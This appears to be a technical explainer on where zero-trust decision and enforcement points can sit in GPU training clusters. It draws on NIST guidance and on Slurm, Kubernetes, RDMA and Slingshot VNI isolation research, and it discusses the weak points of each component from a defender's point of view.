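# Where zero-trust decision and enforcement points can sit in a GPU cluster

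## The zero-trust components and the networks of a GPU cluster

Zero-trust architecture is an approach to computer security that checks each request for a resource before a connection opens, rather than granting a user or machine access merely for being on the right network. Older designs put a firewall at the edge of an organisation's network and left the inside open, so an intruder who got past the firewall could move freely from machine to machine. A zero-trust design assumes that an intruder is already inside. The idea goes back at least to 2004, when the Jericho Forum, an industry group, argued against relying on network edges. The name comes from John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) is the standard description of the approach, issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special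 Publication 800-207.

The zero-trust components were designed for offices, with their laptops, remote staff, personnel databases and cloud services. Borchert, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, kept to that setting when they built 19 example systems from commercial products with 24 collaborators. A cluster for training AI models joins hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) in one calculation. Its designers have worked hard to move data from one machine's memory to another's with as little as possible in between, but zero trust depends on having an enforcement point between them.

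### The decision point and the enforcement point

SP 800-207 describes access as a relation between a subject and a resource. The subject is a user, application or device, and the resource is the data or computing service it requests. Three components control the subject's access to the resource.

The policy engine decides whether the subject may use the resource. It bases the decision on the subject's identity and privileges, the state of the machine making the request (its operating system version and patches, for instance), the resource's requirements and reports of current threats. An organisation can configure the engine to require that every criterion in a list is met, or to compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The engine can also evaluate each request in isolation or take the subject's recent behaviour into account, which makes a stolen account easier to spot.

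The policy administrator carries out the policy engine's decision by issuing the credentials for the session and sending commands to open or shut the connection. The engine and the administrator together make up the decision point, and some products combine them in a single service.

The enforcement point sits on the path between subject and resource, where it opens, monitors and closes the connection. It can have two parts, such as an agent on the subject's laptop and a gateway in front of the resource.

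NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, a supplement to the 2025 guide, breaks an access request into steps. Suppose a researcher's laptop needs to reach a server that holds training data. The laptop presents its identity and credentials to the enforcement point, which forwards them to the policy engine. The engine collects any other information it needs, such as the researcher's privileges and the laptop's patch level. The decision point then sends its decision to the enforcement point, which sets up the session if access is granted. If the enforcement point consists of an agent and a gateway, the policy administrator configures the channel between them and may supply a network address, port number and session key for it.

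After that, the enforcement point continues to report what the laptop does, periodically makes it prove its identity again, and collects fresh information about its software. If a check fails, or if someone reports a flaw in the laptop's software, the decision point can instruct the enforcement point to limit or end the session.

NIST acknowledges two limits on enforcement points that matter in a cluster. First, an enforcement point would ideally hold every request in a session until the decision point had ruled on it, but NIST accepts that this may be impractical. In most cases the enforcement point applies a set of rules and consults the decision point only at intervals. Second, an enforcement point in the middle of an encrypted session cannot read the requests, so it has to sit next to the subject or the resource, or receive a readable copy from another system.

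The arrangement also concentrates control over access in the policy engine and the policy administrator. Anyone who can edit the engine's rules can deliberately or accidentally change who has access to what, and an attacker who takes over the administrator can open connections that the policy forbids. Rose and colleagues therefore want operators to log and audit every change to either component.

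### The implicit trust zone

Behind every enforcement point is an implicit trust zone, an area where no further checks take place. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport boarding area, where passengers mix with staff and aircrew and everyone is trusted because they have all passed the security checkpoint.

Rose and colleagues add that an enforcement point cannot apply further policy beyond its place in the flow of traffic. In a cluster of 1,000 nodes behind a single gateway, the gateway can block unknown users and known users who lack the right privileges. Even with a stricter policy, it cannot stop node 12 from reading the memory of node 700, because that traffic starts and ends behind it. Only another enforcement point, closer to node 700, would shrink the implicit trust zone, which Rose and colleagues want to be as small as possible.

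Of their ten requirements for the network, three matter most in a cluster.

- The organisation can observe all traffic. It records the packets even where it cannot inspect their contents, and it extracts details such as destination, time and device identity to inform the policy engine. Rose and colleagues concede that much of the traffic, possibly most of it, may be opaque to network analysis tools, which leaves the operator to work from those details alone.
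- Nobody can reach a resource without going through an enforcement point. A companion requirement has all business traffic pass through one or more of them. Some infrastructure has to stay open to everyone, such as the servers that translate names into network addresses.
- The control plane and the data plane are logically separate. The control plane carries messages among the policy engine, the policy administrator and the enforcement points, and ordinary machines have no direct access to it. The data plane carries the work itself. Enforcement points have to communicate on both.

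These components must also scale with the load. A slow enforcement point delays every task that depends on it, which in an office means a web page loads late but in a training run can leave thousands of GPUs waiting.

There are four common ways to deploy the components. In the agent-and-gateway model, an agent on each subject's machine sends requests to a gateway directly in front of the resource. In the enclave model, the gateway sits at the boundary of a group of resources, such as a data centre, and may not be able to protect each one individually. In the portal model, one gateway receives requests from devices that have no agent, so it has little information about them. In the sandbox model, approved applications run in isolated compartments, such as containers or virtual machines, and the enforcement point refuses requests from anything else on the same machine.

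A cluster that users enter through a login server fits the enclave or portal model without changes to the machines inside. Rose and colleagues recommend enclaves for data centres that cannot have a gateway in front of each resource, which is a fair description of many clusters. It is harder to determine how much closer to each GPU an operator can move the access check.

### Nodes, GPUs and networks

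A cluster consists of nodes, which are servers with ordinary processors (CPUs), main memory, network cards and, in a training cluster, several GPUs, each with its own fast memory. NVIDIA's DGX B300, for example, has eight GPUs. During training, each GPU works on part of the model or part of the data, and the GPUs repeatedly exchange intermediate results. One late exchange delays the others, so operators buy the fastest networks they can and resist anything that slows them.

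Oracle, which rents GPU clusters to cloud customers, distinguishes three networks. The front-end network links the nodes to storage, to other services and, where the operator allows it, to the internet. The back-end network links the nodes to one another for training traffic. In most clusters it runs on InfiniBand, a technology from supercomputing, or on Ethernet adapted for this traffic. The accelerator interconnect lets one GPU load from and store to another's memory as if it were its own. NVIDIA's version is NVLink, which stays inside one node or spans several, depending on the product.

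NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists eight racks of the GB200 NVL72 system. Each rack joins 72 GPUs through NVLink switches, for a total of 576. Cisco sells a design for NVIDIA's later GB300 racks that goes up to 16 racks, or 1,152 GPUs. Two GPUs in the same rack can use each other's memory over NVLink, while two GPUs in different racks communicate over the back-end network. Two jobs may therefore share one network but not another, depending on where the scheduler places them.

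Vendors divide the networks slightly differently. Oracle counts storage traffic as part of the front-end network, whereas NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* and Cisco's design both give storage its own network. In both arrangements, the access-control concern is who can reach the data, but separate switches give the operator one more place to check access.

Operators also need a management network, which NVIDIA divides in two. Administrators use in-band management, which goes through the node's operating system, to install software and to start and monitor jobs. Out-of-band management reaches a small controller on the node's circuit board and works even when the operating system has crashed, so anyone with access to it can switch the node off or reinstall its operating system. In one version of the SuperPOD, NVIDIA specifies in-band switches with 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second and out-of-band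 switches whose 48 main ports run at 1 gigabit per second. An order to cut off a node needs little bandwidth, so the slower network can carry it.

Control of the node's operating system varies too. On a shared university machine, the operator keeps control, and users run their programs without administrator rights. Oracle rents out bare metal, so the customer gets the whole machine with no hypervisor (the layer that normally separates virtual machines from the hardware) and has full administrator rights, known as root. Oracle's engineers assume that some customers will use those rights to attack the network. Under that assumption, the subject can tamper with anything that runs in the node's operating system.

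### The four zones of SP 800-223

NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security*, SP 800-223 (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), divides a high-performance computer into four zones by function. It covers supercomputing in general, including AI training. A follow-up, SP 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, May 2026), adapts 60 of NIST's standard security controls to these systems.

The access zone, where users authenticate, contains the login servers, web portals and data transfer nodes. It is the only zone connected directly to outside networks. The management zone runs the job scheduler, the configuration databases and the logs, and administrators reach it through extra controls such as a separate login or a hardened intermediate server. The high-performance computing zone holds the compute nodes, the fast network between them and a slower internal network for maintenance traffic. The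 data storage zone holds the file systems for training data and results.

The access zone works much like an enclave gateway in SP 800-207, but users share a good deal beyond it. Guo and colleagues observe that file permissions and operating-system enforcement on each machine are often the only boundaries between users. They also warn that, in some configurations, root access on one compute node may give root access on every system in the computer. In a cluster configured that way, the implicit trust zone covers everything behind the login server, even if the operator has carefully divided the machines on paper.

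They attribute the weakness partly to what users want. Many users consider security worthwhile only if it does not noticeably slow the machine, and buyers prefer to spend on performance. A proposed enforcement point on the back-end network therefore has to be acceptable to users and buyers as well as technically workable.

### How RDMA works

Most back-end traffic uses remote direct memory access (RDMA). In ordinary networking, the sender's operating system copies data from an application and sends it, and the receiver's operating system copies it into the receiving application's memory. This system software can inspect or refuse each transfer. RDMA removes this software from the transfer. NVIDIA's *RDMA-aware Networks Programming Guide* explains that the operating system helps to establish a channel, after which applications exchange messages without its further intervention.

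Suppose that a process on node A has to write a block of results into the memory of a process on node B.

1. The process on B registers a memory region. It gives a starting address, a length and a set of permissions, for example that remote machines may write but not read. Registration produces a local key, for B's own use, and a remote key, which another machine must present. The process on A registers the buffer that holds its results in the same way.
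2. Each process creates a queue pair, consisting of a send queue and a receive queue. This is the end of the connection, much as a socket is in ordinary networking. Each process also assigns its queue pair and its memory regions to a protection domain, a group whose members can work only with one another.
3. The two processes exchange details. Each learns the identifier of the other's queue pair, and B gives A the address of its memory region and the remote key. They can do this over an ordinary network connection. Both then switch their queue pairs to a ready state.
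4. The process on A places a work request in its send queue, with the location of its own data, the address on B and the remote key. A's network card picks up the request, divides the data into packets and sends them. B's card checks the key and the permissions and writes the data into B's memory.

The first three steps form the control path and involve the operating system on each node. The fourth is the data path, which the two nodes can use repeatedly once the connection exists. Neither process makes a system call (a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system) to transfer data, and B's CPU takes no part in the transfer. B receives no notice of an ordinary read or write, as NVIDIA points out. A variant of the write operation notifies the receiver by delivering a four-byte value with the data, but the sender chooses whether to use that variant.

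The control path of an RDMA connection sets up transfers between two applications. It is easily confused with the control plane of SP 800-207, which carries decisions from the policy administrator to the enforcement points. A cluster can set up RDMA connections without consulting any decision point, unless the operator has arranged for one to take part.

Guo and colleagues point out that when direct memory access between nodes bypasses the kernel, the kernel's protections are lost. Their example is SELinux, an extension of Linux that restricts what each program may do. B's network card still checks the remote key by comparing a number and a set of permissions, but it does not check who is running the process on A or whether the policy that admitted A an hour ago still holds.

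GPUDirect is NVIDIA's name for transfers that bypass the host's main memory and move data directly between a GPU's memory and a network card, a storage device or another GPU. Combined with RDMA, it lets a process on one node read or write GPU memory on another node without involving either node's CPU or operating system in the transfer.

### Four questions to ask of each component

Schedulers, host software, network cards, switches and storage gateways can each perform some of the functions of a decision or enforcement point. How much each can do depends on the answers to four questions.

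SP 800-207 calls for an enforcement point that no one can bypass, but a GPU cluster has several networks, and traffic on one can bypass an enforcement point on another. For example, all traffic from outside passes through a firewall on the front-end network, but traffic between GPUs over NVLink does not. Whether traffic passes through an enforcement point can also differ between the two stages of a single RDMA connection, because the operating system takes part in the control path but not the data path.

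Where an enforcement point sits affects whether the subject can tamper with it. A filter in the node's operating system may hold against a user without administrator rights, but a bare-metal tenant, who has those rights, can delete it. If the same filter is on a switch, the tenant can't reach it, though the operator's administrators and anyone who has stolen their credentials can still change it.

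A component might distinguish only the ports that cables plug into, or it might distinguish nodes, jobs, processes or individual memory regions. Whatever it cannot distinguish ends up in the same implicit trust zone. For example, a switch that can distinguish nodes but not jobs cannot admit one job and refuse another on the same node.

An enforcement point must be able to close a session as well as open one. Some components only issue a credential or approve a connection at the start, and are not on the path afterward. If the decision point later withdraws its approval, such a component can refuse the next connection but can't end the current one. This delay can be much longer in a GPU cluster than in an office, where the next connection may be minutes away, because a training job can keep the same queue pairs open for weeks.

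## The scheduler and control plane as decision point

Users of a shared cluster submit jobs to a scheduler rather than starting programs on the compute nodes directly. The scheduler chooses the nodes, starts each job and ends it when its time runs out. To do this, it records each job's user, project, nodes, GPUs and deadline. A policy engine needs much the same information, which a switch or network card lacks unless another program supplies it. The scheduler is therefore the natural place to decide who may use which part of the cluster.

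A job is also a convenient unit for such decisions. It has a beginning, an end and a list of nodes, so an operator can treat it as a session in the sense of SP 800-207. The scheduler can both start and end that session. When a job is cancelled, the scheduler's software on the nodes kills the job's processes, and the operating system closes any queue pairs they had open.

A job's traffic does not pass through the scheduler. Once a job has started, the scheduler does not see what data the job reads or which machines it contacts, so other components have to enforce the scheduler's decision.

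NIST gives the scheduler this role. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), the public draft of SP 800-234, limits users to the compute nodes that the batch scheduler has assigned to them. Administrators can also enter the compute nodes, and only they can enter the management zone, where the scheduler runs. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) keeps the draft's framework and tailors the same number of controls to the same NIST baseline. The wording about assigned nodes comes from the draft.

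The draft is less strict about what happens after a job starts. SP 800-207 calls for repeated checks during a session, but the draft notes that operators of these systems often set the re-authentication interval to infinity, because a forced login can interrupt a running job. It advises them to end a user's access to a compute node only when the job completes. A decision made on the first day of a training run can therefore stand for weeks. An operator could cap jobs at 24 hours to force a new decision every day, but saving and reloading the model would take time at each restart.

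The draft also does not require a check on each connection between nodes. It treats connections that a job sets up between its own processes on different nodes as authorised internal connections. Guo and colleagues add that a system with several tenants may need its own overlay.

### A job in Slurm

Many supercomputers and training clusters use a scheduler called Slurm. Its controller, slurmctld, runs on a head node, and an agent called slurmd runs on every compute node. Suppose a researcher asks for eight nodes for two days.

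The controller first checks the submission. *Job Submit Plugin API*, by SchedMD, the company that maintains Slurm, describes an optional plugin that lets an operator inspect, change or reject a request. According to the manual, the controller calls the plugin for jobs from Slurm's standard commands, but it is unclear from this whether a user could avoid the plugin by calling Slurm's programming interface directly. In *Too many associations*, Jackson (2023) examined the code and found that all submission paths seem to pass through the plugin.

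Slurm has a similar filter that runs on the user's side and is much easier to avoid. SchedMD's *cli_filter Plugin API* warns that a user can disable this filter by loading a different configuration file, so operators should repeat any policy in the submit plugin. The submit plugin receives the job's parameters and the cluster's partitions (the groups of nodes that jobs can request). Sitkiewicz's *Customization of (error) messages after the job submission* points out that it does not receive how much of its quota the account has used. Slurm's built-in code checks those limits later, so the policy engine is split between that code and the operator's script.

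If the request passes, the controller allocates eight nodes and Slurm prepares them with scripts called prologs. According to SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide*, the controller runs one prolog on the head node at allocation, and slurmd runs another on each compute node, normally as root. By default the compute-node prolog runs when the job first starts something on that node, but a setting makes it run at allocation instead. An operator can use this prolog to mount the project's data or open network permissions, and a matching script, the epilog, to undo those changes when the job ends.

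A script that withdraws network permissions is safer on the compute node than on the Slurm controller. According to documentation from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPU clusters, if a prolog or epilog fails on a compute node, Slurm drains the node, giving it no further jobs until someone has dealt with the fault. If the controller's epilog fails, Slurm only writes a log entry, so the old permission could survive into the next job.

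Another check applies if the researcher logs in to one of the eight nodes, for example to watch the job. SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* describes a module that refuses SSH logins from users with no running job on the node, though it always admits root. The module checks the job steps already running on that node and does not have to contact the controller. It then places the login session inside the user's job, so that the job's resource limits apply and Slurm can clean up the session when the job ends. If the user has several jobs on the node, the module may place the session in the wrong one, and the session may then close earlier than expected.

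The login check depends on careful configuration. Ratnasamy (2025), in *slurm_pam_adopt module not working*, reported a cluster where users could still log in to nodes without a job after the operator had installed the module. Another site traced a similar fault to its configuration of PAM, the Linux framework for login checks. Ratnasamy (2026), in *pam_slurm_adopt*, described a cluster where the module blocked users without a job, but a user with a job could use more memory over SSH than the job had reserved. The SSH session also stayed open after the job ended, so the scheduler controlled who could log in but not when their access ended.

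### A job in Kubernetes

Kubernetes comes from cloud computing and starts and supervises containers, which are packaged programs that share a node's operating system but each have a restricted view of it. It groups containers into pods, and one job can consist of many pods on different nodes. Users send requests to a central API server, and a request for a new job goes through four stages.

1. **Authentication.** The API server establishes who sent the request, usually from a certificate or a signed token.
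2. **Authorization.** Under role-based access control, the API server looks up whether the sender's role permits this action on this kind of object. A role might allow its holder to create jobs in one project's section of the cluster and nowhere else.
3. **Admission control.** A further set of rules examines the contents of the request and can change or reject it. An operator might refuse any pod that asks for root access to the node, even from a user who may otherwise create pods.
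4. **Placement and device allocation.** The Kubernetes scheduler picks a node with enough free GPUs and other devices for each pod. The kubelet, an agent on that node, obtains the devices through a device plugin and starts the containers with access to them.

Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026) give an example of the third stage in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*. They ran Kubernetes on part of Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer in Bristol that otherwise uses Slurm. A job there gets its own isolated network only if it carries a particular annotation. The team wrote an admission rule that adds the annotation to new clusters of Ray, a system for spreading AI programs over several nodes. If the API server cannot apply the rule, it rejects the request. The rule does not overwrite an existing annotation, so a user who has already set another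 value keeps it. An operator who wanted to make isolation compulsory would need a second rule to reject such values.

The three zero-trust roles fall to different programs in the two systems.

| Role | Slurm | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Controller, with its submit plugin | API server for authorization and admission; scheduler for the choice of node |
| Policy administrator | Controller and slurmd, through prologs and epilogs | Kubelet, with its device and network plugins |
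| Enforcement point | Login module and operating system on each node | API server for requests to Kubernetes; operating system on each node for devices |

SP 800-207 allows one program to perform several roles. The Kubernetes API server, for example, decides whether a user may create a job and also enforces that decision, because the request has to pass through it. In Slurm, the controller makes the decision and starts to carry it out. An intruder who takes over either program therefore gains several roles at once.

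None of the enforcement points in the table checks RDMA packets. Kubernetes network policies restrict which pods may communicate, but Watson and colleagues point out that these policies apply to ordinary IP traffic, not RDMA. Slurm's login module covers only logins. For the scheduler's decision to apply to the back-end network, another component must translate "this job has these eight nodes" into a property that network hardware can check.

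### From the job to the packet on Slingshot

HPE's Slingshot network, which many leading supercomputers use, has such a translation, which relies on two kinds of permission. A VNI is an integer that labels an isolated network, as a VLAN number does on an office network. A CXI service is an entry in the network card's driver that lists which users may use which VNIs on that card. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two work together when Slurm runs the cluster.

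1. Slurm gives the job a VNI. The scheme depends on no two users holding the same VNI at once, so some program has to keep track of which numbers are taken.
2. On each of the job's nodes, slurmd creates a CXI service that ties the user to the VNI. Creating one requires root rights, which the user lacks.
3. A process in the job requests an RDMA endpoint, Slingshot's counterpart of a queue pair. The driver reads the user and group ID of the process and looks for a CXI service that lists one of them together with the requested VNI. Without a match, it refuses.
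4. The card tags every packet from that endpoint with the VNI. If the operator has turned on strict enforcement, the switch forwards a packet only when both the sending and the receiving card have been granted that VNI. The receiving card also compares the VNI and address with those of the endpoint before it delivers the data.

In zero-trust terms, Slurm's controller is the policy engine, and slurmd acts as policy administrator on each node. The driver, the card and the switch are enforcement points. The driver checks the user's identity only once, when the process creates the endpoint. The card and the switch check every packet, but only its label and address. If an operator removes a user from a CXI service during a job, the user's existing endpoints do not have to authenticate again. To cut the user off at once, the operator has to kill the processes or change what the switch allows.

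A process that the driver refuses may also still reach the network. Watson and colleagues describe how, when endpoint creation fails, the communication library tries other CXI services until it finds one that the process may use. An operator who leaves a default service open to everyone therefore gives every process access to a shared network.

#### Identity inside containers

This arrangement works on a conventional Slurm cluster, where the operating system guarantees each user's ID, but fails with containers. A Linux feature called a user namespace can give a container its own set of user IDs, so a person may be root inside the container and an ordinary user outside it. As root, that person can switch to any user ID in the container, and the unmodified Slingshot driver accepts that ID without verifying it. Friese and colleagues conclude that such a user can impersonate any member of any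 CXI service.

HPE could change the driver to look up the user ID outside the container, but this would not help with Kubernetes. Kubernetes has its own identity system and, according to Friese and colleagues, runs all its containers under a single Linux user, so the driver could not tell two tenants' containers apart.

Friese and colleagues chose the network namespace as the identity instead. This Linux feature gives each container its own view of the network devices. The kernel assigns every network namespace a number, and software outside the container decides which namespace it belongs to, so a program inside cannot change the number the way it could change its user ID. They extended the driver to read the number from the process that requests an endpoint and compare it with the number in the CXI service. Containers in different network namespaces can then have different permissions,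 even on the same node and under the same Linux user.

The drawback is that processes sharing a network namespace also share its Slingshot permissions, so the driver no longer distinguishes one user from another within a pod. It relies on Kubernetes to have put the right containers in the right namespace. The policy engine therefore has to look up the person and the project before the container starts.

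#### Assigning and reusing VNIs

The rest of the system by Friese and colleagues connects these permissions to Kubernetes jobs. A user requests Slingshot access by adding an annotation to the job. A controller detects the new job and obtains an unused VNI from a database. The database assigns the VNI in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests can't receive the same number. When Kubernetes starts one of the job's containers, a network plugin on the node reads the container's namespace number, fetches the VNI and creates the CXI service. If the plugin can't get a VNI, the container doesn't start. To let several jobs communicate, a user can first reserve a named VNI and then have each job refer to it.

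When the job ends, the system must not give its VNI to another tenant too early. Kubernetes can mark a job as finished while some of its pods are still shutting down, and a pod with an open endpoint could then exchange data with the next tenant's processes. The network plugin therefore gives pods at most 30 seconds to shut down, and the database does not reassign a VNI until more than 30 seconds after its release. A named VNI stays reserved until every job that uses it has ended.

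These rules make up for the single identity check. The driver never re-examines an open endpoint, so the system waits until the processes that could hold one should be gone. If a node lost contact with Kubernetes and left a pod running past the time limit, the wait alone would not stop that pod from using the old VNI.

Friese and colleagues tested the system on two nodes. Network speed and delay stayed within 1% of the comparison runs, a difference they attributed to normal variation. The median delay in starting a job grew by 3.5% when they submitted jobs at a rate that rose from one to ten a second and then fell again, and by 1.6% when they submitted 500 at once. Kubernetes itself accounted for most of the total delay. The small overhead makes sense, because the software does its work before the job begins and leaves packet checks to hardware that performs them anyway. However, two nodes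 is a small test, and it did not cover a job that needs thousands of permissions at once.

#### What Isambard-AI found

Watson and colleagues deployed the same design on Isambard-AI and tested its isolation. Two containers with the same VNI could communicate, on one node and across two, but communication stopped when the team changed the VNI on one side. The team then gave a third container a victim's service number and VNI and had it try to listen in. The driver refused to create an endpoint because the third container was in a different network namespace. Watson and colleagues call this a preliminary penetration test. It shows that the two numbers alone do not grant access, whereas a remote key works for anyone who can reach the memory region with it.

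Small messages took about 3.11 microseconds between Kubernetes containers, compared with 2.22 without Kubernetes. The added delay was the same with isolation on or off, so the VNI checks did not cause it. Watson and colleagues attribute it to crossing the network namespace boundary. For large messages, all configurations reached the network's full 200 gigabits per second. The delay would barely affect a training job that exchanges large blocks of data, but it might noticeably slow one that sends many small messages.

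The deployment also ran into problems that the two-node test had not revealed.

- Each CXI service takes one of only three hardware pools that a network card has for users. Since every isolated pod needs its own service, a card can serve three such pods at once. Watson and colleagues suggest letting several pods share a service, which can manage more than one VNI.
- Argo, the software that ran the jobs, kept a record of each workflow after it finished, and the VNI stayed reserved for as long as the record existed. The cluster gradually ran out of VNIs until the team set the records to expire.
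- Containers needed files from the node to use Slingshot, so the team ran them in a part of Kubernetes that permits privileged containers. Watson and colleagues warn that this gives attackers a broad target and undermines the isolation.

The last problem is the most serious for access control, because the scheme works only if a container cannot choose its network namespace. A container with full root rights on the node may be able to enter another container's namespace, and the driver would then treat it as that other container. Admission rules could allow the few files that Slingshot needs and forbid everything else, and Watson and colleagues propose such controls.

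### When the decision point is unreachable

A decision point can go offline through an attack, an operator's mistake or a surge in requests. Rose and colleagues note that this can stop a whole organisation from working. They recommend running copies in several places, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. Enforcement points therefore need a rule for what to do when they cannot reach a decision point. They can refuse new requests or carry on under the last policy they received.

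In the Slingshot system, jobs that request a VNI cannot start while the VNI service is down, but running jobs keep their endpoints and continue to communicate. This is sensible for a training cluster because new jobs usually wait in a queue anyway, whereas interrupting a running job leaves thousands of GPUs idle.

Even so, an outage of the decision point can stop a job that is already running. Large training runs lose nodes to hardware faults, and the job then has to restart with a replacement. The replacement needs an allocation, a VNI and new endpoints, all of which require the decision point. A run might therefore continue for hours during an outage but be unable to recover if a node fails.

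Enforcement points can avoid this by continuing to apply the last known policy, but they won't receive new restrictions. If an operator blocks a stolen account during the outage, they will continue to admit it. An attacker who expects to lose access then has a reason to cut off the decision point and keep it cut off. Permissions that expire automatically would limit the damage if each node can check the expiry time without the controller.

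Slurm's login module decides based on the jobs on the node, so it can still admit those jobs' owners when the central controller is down. If it cannot reach even the local slurmd, the outcome depends on a setting. In the cluster Ratnasamy described, that setting denied the login.

A check can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. TensorWave's *job submission lua plugin*, a guide from another GPU cloud provider, explains that Slurm's controller keeps the last working version of the operator's submission script. However, a new script that fails to load can also leave the controller with no check on submitted jobs. For the login module, SchedMD suggests a setting that skips the check if the module's file is missing, so that a shared file system outage does not lock everyone out. This is a reasonable precaution for an operator who has to repair the node, but the login check is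 absent until the file is available again.

#### Reconciliation

After an outage, the settings on the nodes may no longer match the decision point's current decisions. A node might have missed an order to delete a permission, or a job might have ended while its node was offline. Kubernetes handles this through reconciliation, in which controllers compare the intended state stored in the API server with the observed state and make changes until the two match.

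In the system by Friese and colleagues, Kubernetes calls the VNI service whenever a relevant job appears or changes. The service returns the settings that should exist, and Kubernetes creates any that are missing. Repeating the call gives the same result, so a lost or duplicated message does not use up a second VNI. Another call releases the VNI before Kubernetes deletes the job's record.

A controller can reconcile only the settings it observes. The network plugin deletes CXI services when containers shut down, but Friese and colleagues say that this clean-up works only if the plugin is available throughout the containers' lifetime. Otherwise, an old service can remain on the card even though the namespace it refers to may no longer exist. An operator would want a periodic check that lists the services on each node and removes any without a live container.

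Reconciliation also does not correct a mistake in the intended state. On Isambard-AI, the finished workflows still existed as records, so the system preserved their VNIs as designed. Likewise, if an intruder changes the stored policy, the controllers will spread the altered version to the nodes and undo any manual repair that conflicts with it.

### What an attacker gains from the scheduler

Among the threats that SP 800-207 lists, subversion of the decision process is the worst for a cluster. The driver, the card and the switch enforce the scheduler's decisions, so an intruder who controls the scheduler does not have to defeat them. On Slingshot, the intruder could place a job in a victim's VNI, and the network would deliver the job's packets. On any cluster, the intruder could assign a job to the victim's nodes, and the login module would then admit the job's owner.

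Because slurmd normally runs the compute-node prolog script as root, anyone who can alter the script can run commands as root on every node that uses it. An intruder could then read the memory of jobs on those nodes and disable checks in the nodes' operating systems.

A compromised node can also undermine the scheduler. Many Slurm clusters authenticate messages with MUNGE, which relies on a secret key that all the nodes share. Anyone with root access to one node can read the key and forge a message from any user, so the scheduler's decisions can be trusted only if every node that holds the key is secure.

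An intruder with root on a compromised Slingshot node can create a CXI service for any VNI, but if the switch enforces its own list of which card may use which VNI, it will drop packets that carry a VNI the card has not been granted. This is a good reason to keep the list at the switch, where the node cannot change it. The list gives no protection if the intruder also controls the program that fills it in.

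Even read access to the scheduler is useful to an attacker. Rose and colleagues warn that stored policies show which accounts are worth stealing. A scheduler's records also show which project is using the most GPUs, where its jobs are running and when they will end. An attacker who wanted a model's weights would learn from these records which nodes to target.

A stolen user account gives an attacker much less access. The attacker can submit jobs within the user's quota, log in to the nodes that run them and reach the user's data, but the scheduler should still refuse access to nodes allocated to other users. A policy engine could detect the theft from a change in the account's behaviour, but Slurm's submit plugin does not receive the account's history, so an operator would have to supply it from another source.

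Attackers can also target the software agents that administer a cluster. Rose and colleagues point out that such agents often authenticate by simpler means than people do, for example with a stored key and no second factor, and that an attacker may trick an agent into using its rights on the attacker's behalf. A cluster depends on these agents because no person could approve every job's network permissions. The VNI controller of Friese and colleagues acts on an annotation in a job, and their design assumes users cannot create VNI records themselves or work in another project's section of Kubernetes. If an operator grants either right by mistake, a user can misdirect the controller without breaking into it.

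The draft of SP 800-234 gives the management zone stricter treatment than the compute nodes for these reasons. Administrators should reach it by a path separate from the users' path, and normal re-authentication should apply. Operators should log activity there in more detail than in any other zone. The Kubernetes deployment on Isambard-AI lacked this separation because its control plane ran on the same nodes as the Slingshot workloads. This caused problems with network addresses, and Watson and colleagues propose moving the control plane off the Slingshot network.

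## Software on the host as enforcement point

A Linux program has to make a system call to open a file, start another program or connect to another machine, and the kernel can deny that call. The kernel can also identify which process made the call and which user owns that process, so host software can apply the scheduler's decisions more finely than a switch that only distinguishes nodes.

Linux has several places where an operator can add checks. File permissions are the oldest. Netfilter, the kernel's packet filter, examines network traffic. Control groups (cgroups) limit how much of a resource a group of processes may use. eBPF lets an operator load small programs into a running kernel and have them run whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process opening a file. Depending on where in the kernel it is attached, an eBPF program can either block the event or only record it.

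| Operation | What host software can check | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a file | User, path, reading or writing | Further system calls for most reads and writes |
| Opening a TCP or UDP connection | Process and user at each end | Every packet passes through the kernel |
| Starting a container | Its rights, its devices and its view of the network | The kernel handles its system calls like any other program's |
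| Opening the device file of a GPU or network card | User and device | The program may then control the device directly |
| Creating a queue pair or memory region | Process, user and number of objects | RDMA transfers make no system calls |

*HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes extensive checks of this kind on MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputers. Users there see only their own processes. A kernel change stops them from making files readable by everyone, so they can share data only through approved project groups. The scheduler gives each GPU to one user, and the permissions on the GPU's device file block access by everyone else. Users can run containers but have to build them on their own computers, because building one requires administrator rights. When a job ends, a script clears the GPU's memory, since the GPU cannot detect that it is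 about to pass to another user.

Such checks can cover the control path of an RDMA connection, because a process creates its queue pair through the network card's device file. On the data path, the process notifies the card of new work by writing to a register called a doorbell, without going through the kernel, so netfilter rules and eBPF programs attached to the kernel's send functions never run for these transfers.

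### Kubernetes network policies

A Kubernetes network policy lists the pods, groups of pods or address ranges that a pod may communicate with. Without a policy, every pod can communicate with every other pod. An operator can reverse this default with a policy that denies everything and then add permissions one at a time. A connection between two pods must then satisfy both the sender's outgoing rules and the receiver's incoming rules, which comes close to what SP 800-207 recommends.

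The API server stores the policies, but a network plugin has to enforce them. According to *Network Policies* in the official Kubernetes documentation, a policy has no effect if the cluster's plugin does not support policies. Even with a suitable plugin, several gaps remain.

- A policy that denies everything is certain to block only TCP, UDP and SCTP, a less common protocol for carrying messages. Plugins may treat other protocols differently.
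- Some pods use the node's own network instead of a separate one. Most plugins cannot distinguish these pods' traffic from the node's and ignore them when they apply policies to pods.
- A pod always accepts traffic from the node it runs on.
- If an operator tightens a policy, the plugin determines whether existing connections close.
- The policy interface has no way to log which connections the plugin allowed or blocked, so an operator needs another tool to meet NIST's requirement to observe traffic.

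The policies do not cover RDMA because a plugin works only on the kernel's network system. Friese and colleagues explain that programs on Slingshot reach RDMA through a character device, a special file outside that system, so routing tables and network namespaces do not apply to it. A pod with access to the device can therefore exchange RDMA traffic even under a policy that denies everything. Such a policy does not stop RDMA over Ethernet either. The current version wraps each message in a UDP packet, but the network card builds these packets itself, so the node's kernel cannot filter them.

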